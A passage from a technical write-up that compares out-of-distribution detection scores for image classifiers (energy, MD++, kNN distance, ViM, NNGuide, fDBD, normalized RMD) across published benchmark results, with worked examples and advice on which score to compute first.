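| ViT-L, ImageNet-21K, original recipe | 40.8% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 34.0% | 30.9% | 26.8% |
| EVA02-L | 27.0% | 22.6% | 20.3% | 25.8% | 19.7% | 17.7% |
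| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-1K | 61.4% | 90.9% | 60.1% | 58.7% | 54.2% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 72.0% | 95.9% | 65.4% | 67.8% | 49.5% | 52.0% |

Energy had a lower FPR95 than plain MD on 12 of the 44 networks and than kNN on 21. Its average was poor because its failures were so large. But softmax confidence, the maximum logit and energy never outperformed MD++. GEN did so once, by 0.7 points on a DeiT3-B. MD++ also had the lowest worst-case FPR95, at 52.5%, compared with 67.7% for GEN and 95.9% for energy.

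Pretraining explains much of the variation in the energy score. Energy averaged 38.5% and MD++ 28.8% on the 24 networks listed as pretrained on a larger dataset, compared with 70.4% and 42.3% on the other 20. Many of those 20 were also trained with heavy augmentation and label smoothing, which probably adds to the gap.

The clearest exception to MD++'s lead is the ResNet-50 in *MahaVar*. On this network, SCALE, which rescales the features and then computes the energy score, had an average FPR95 of 38.3%, against 45.1% for MD++. On the same study's Swin-B and ViT-B, SCALE's FPR95 was 87.6% and 72.4%, while MD++ stayed below 50%. The unmodified energy score also did better on this ResNet-50 than on the one tested by Müller and Hein, with an FPR95 of 64.3% against 95.9%. The architecture and OOD sets are the same, so the difference probably comes from training.

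### Why mistakes need a different score

An input near a class boundary should get low softmax confidence because the classifier is likely to be wrong about it. But its feature distance should be small if many training examples lie nearby.

In the two-class example, the points (−2, 0) and (2, 0) are both one standard deviation from the class mean at (0, 0), so both have an MD of 1. Softmax confidence is 0.98 at the first and 0.50 at the second. The example's classifier is the best possible one, so these are also the chances that its answer is correct. Mistakes are concentrated on the side of the class that faces the other class, but MD is the same at matching points on both sides.

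Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared how well 22 scores separate correct from incorrect predictions on ID test images. GEN and softmax confidence, both simple probability scores, led on both the convolutional VGG-13 networks and the fine-tuned ViTs. On VGG-13, a learned confidence output, which some networks have alongside their class scores, was also among the leaders. This pattern is consistent with an earlier result from Postels and colleagues, who found that DDU's feature density separated correct from incorrect predictions less well than softmax entropy.

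Most OOD benchmarks put softmax confidence at a disadvantage because they treat every ID test image as familiar, including those the network misclassifies. When softmax gives a misclassified image low confidence, this counts as a false alarm, although a user might want the image rejected. In Krumpl and colleagues' study of 56 ResNet-50s, softmax confidence had a slightly higher AUROC than kNN when the ID images were all correctly classified, and a much lower one when they were all misclassified.

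Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid this by comparing OOD images only with correctly classified ID images. Output scores therefore probably rank higher in their OOD results than in the ImageNet averages above. Which comparison is more relevant depends on whether the user wants to keep or reject ID images that the classifier gets wrong.

### Rankings as the shift grows

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted their OOD sets into near, mid and far by distance from the training data in CLIP's features. On VGG-13, the leading scores changed with this distance:

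- **Near-OOD:** energy and the maximum logit, which the paper calls margin-based, with NNGuide also appearing repeatedly.
- **Mid:** CTM (a cosine-similarity score), fDBD and energy.
- **Far-OOD:** CTM, fDBD and NNGuide.

The ViTs did not follow this progression. Several kinds of score tied for the lead on near-OOD data. On mid and far data, most of the leading scores measured how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. The researchers connect this difference to neural collapse. Class means and classifier weights were closely aligned in the VGG-13 networks but only weakly in the ViTs.

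MD++ outperformed plain MD in 93% of the VGG-13 comparisons and 61% of the ViT comparisons, but it was rarely among the best scores on these small datasets. On ImageNet, MD++ was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other score, while plain MD was best in 6%. The study did not include kNN distance or the relative Mahalanobis distance.

The CIFAR-100 results in *MahaVar* show a similar pattern, although that study counts all ID test images. The table shows average FPR95 for one ResNet-18.

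| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.7% | 81.5% |
| Energy | 76.1% | 79.4% |
| kNN distance | 79.5% | 78.3% |
| MD++ | 78.4% | 66.3% |

Energy was about 2 points better than MD++ on near-OOD images and 13 points worse on far-OOD images. A plausible explanation, based on the familiarity hypothesis, is that missing features lower the logits directly, while far-OOD images can also differ in directions that don't affect the logits.

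The pattern did not fully hold on CIFAR-10 in the same study, where the ranking of energy and MD++ depended on the measure. Energy had a lower FPR95 than MD++ on both near-OOD images (50.0% against 54.8%) and far-OOD images (34.7% against 47.0%). MD++ had a higher AUROC on near-OOD images, and the two were equal on far-OOD images. kNN had the highest average AUROC of all the scores tested.

Results on medical benchmarks also conflict. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite one benchmark in which no score beat softmax confidence across all sources of failure, and another, OpenMIBOOD, in which feature-based scores performed best.

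### Scores that combine both sources

*ViM* starts from the observation that some OOD images stand out in the features but not in the logits, while others do the reverse. It combines the two kinds of evidence by adding a logit for an imaginary unfamiliar class. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the calculation:

1. Shift the features so that the logits no longer need the offsets b_c.
2. Find the D main directions of the shifted training features, and measure the length r(x) of the part of a feature vector outside them.
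3. Multiply this length by a constant α, the sum of the largest logits over the training images divided by the sum of their lengths r. This puts the extra logit on the same scale as the real ones.
4. Add αr(x) to the list of logits and apply softmax. The probability of the extra class is the OOD score.

Suppose an image has logits of 4, 1 and 0. An extra logit of 2 gets a probability of 0.11, and an extra logit of 8 gets 0.98. ViM ranks images in the same order as

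αr(x) − log Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

This is a scaled distance minus the energy score, so either a large residual or small logits can make an image look unfamiliar.

NNGuide, from *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), multiplies an output score by the image's similarity to its neighbors:

score(x) = E(x) · (1/k) Σ_i E(x_i) cos(x, x_i)

E is usually the energy score, the x_i are k training images, and the cosine compares their features with those of the test image. The method picks the neighbors with the highest product of energy and cosine, so it favors training images that the network classifies with high confidence.

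NNGuide can separate two images that have the same energy score. Suppose both images have an energy score of 10, and each image's two nearest neighbors have energy scores of 12 and 10. If the first image has cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to its neighbors, and the second has 0.4 and 0.3, their NNGuide scores are 94 and 39.

*Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) introduced fDBD. This score measures how far the features would have to move to change the network's prediction. If the predicted class k leads class c by f_k(x) − f_c(x), the distance to the boundary between them is this lead divided by ‖w_k − w_c‖. fDBD averages these distances over all other classes and divides by the distance from the overall training mean μ_0:

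score(x) = [1/(C − 1)] Σ_c [(f_k(x) − f_c(x)) / ‖w_k − w_c‖] / ‖φ(x) − μ_0‖

fDBD divides boundary distances by the feature's distance from the mean because boundary distances grow as features move away from the mean, for ID and OOD images alike. It has no settings to tune and doesn't need to store training features.

The two-class example shows how fDBD mixes the properties of its parts. The class boundary is the line z₁ = 2, and the overall mean is (2, 0). The score is 1 at the class mean (0, 0) and only 0.02 at (0, 100), so fDBD detects a shift that softmax misses. But the score is also 1 at (−20, 0), so fDBD accepts that point. At (2, 0.5), an ordinary point on the boundary, fDBD gives the lowest possible score, 0. This problem should be smaller with many classes, because an image is usually close to only a few of the boundaries.

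On Müller and Hein's 44 networks, average FPR95 was 41.9% for ViM, 44.8% for NNGuide and 47.8% for fDBD. Combining evidence helped, as NNGuide outperformed kNN on 41 of the networks. On the other three, the energy score had an FPR95 above 80%. But MD++ was better on average than all three combinations. ViM beat MD++ on seven networks, by at most about 3 points. NNGuide beat it on two, and fDBD on none.

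ViM is strongest when OOD images differ outside the main feature directions. With the ResNet-50 in *MahaVar*, ViM had an FPR95 of 9.7% on Textures but 59.2% on the iNaturalist plants, where MD++ reached 24.9%. On the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, ViM's FPR95 was 84.7%, about 9 points worse than the energy score's.

### The hardest near-OOD images

In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues tested the same kinds of score on 655 mislabeled validation images that show none of ImageNet's classes. The table gives averages over their eight main networks.

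| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 78.4% | 74.0% |
| Energy | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| kNN distance | 82.0% | 69.7% |
| MD | 78.7% | 75.4% |
| ViM | 77.0% | 77.6% |
| MD++ | 72.1% | 78.1% |
| Normalized RMD | 70.3% | 79.6% |

In this comparison, MD++ still ranked first, but the order below it changed. Energy outperformed plain MD and kNN on FPR95, and even softmax confidence outperformed kNN. MD++'s FPR95 lead over energy shrank to about a point, although its AUROC was still almost 5 points higher. MD++ seems to order the images better overall than energy while accepting nearly as many OOD images at the usual threshold.

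On a wider set of 30 networks, a Mahalanobis variant had the lowest FPR95 on 24, and that variant was normalized RMD on 18 of the 24. An output score was best only on a small EfficientNet. The winning margins were often no larger than the sampling error, and no combination of network and score had an FPR95 below 64.4%.

A different kind of output score did better. Vision-language models such as CLIP compare an image with a list of class names. Rozumnyi and colleagues expanded the list of ImageNet classes with about 19,600 language-model-generated names of similar things outside ImageNet. They then scored each image by the share of its similarity that went to ImageNet's own names. FPR95 averaged 58.6% over eight vision-language models and was 51.3% for the best one.

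Using the true names of the unfamiliar objects instead lowered the average to 13.8%. The models' features therefore contain enough information to separate most of these images, and the difficulty is guessing the right names. Generated names were much less competitive on NINCO, where their average FPR95 was 50.4%, while MD++ on EVA02-L reached 16.9%.

### What to compute first

MD++ is the first score to compute for an ImageNet-scale transformer or ConvNeXt. Normalized RMD is also worth computing if the expected OOD inputs resemble the training classes.

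For a small convolutional network trained from scratch, the energy score is worth using alongside MD++. Energy is a good first choice for detecting new classes in the same style of image, but MD++ was much better on CIFAR-100 at detecting images of another kind. SCALE is also worth trying for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, but its results on other networks are poor enough that it needs testing before use.

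If the training images are unavailable, GEN is a safer choice than energy because it failed less badly across the 44 networks. Softmax confidence or GEN is a good first choice for catching wrong answers on familiar inputs. A system that must catch both wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs can use an output score and a distance with separate thresholds. The user can then see whether an input was ambiguous or unfamiliar, which a combined score such as ViM does not show.
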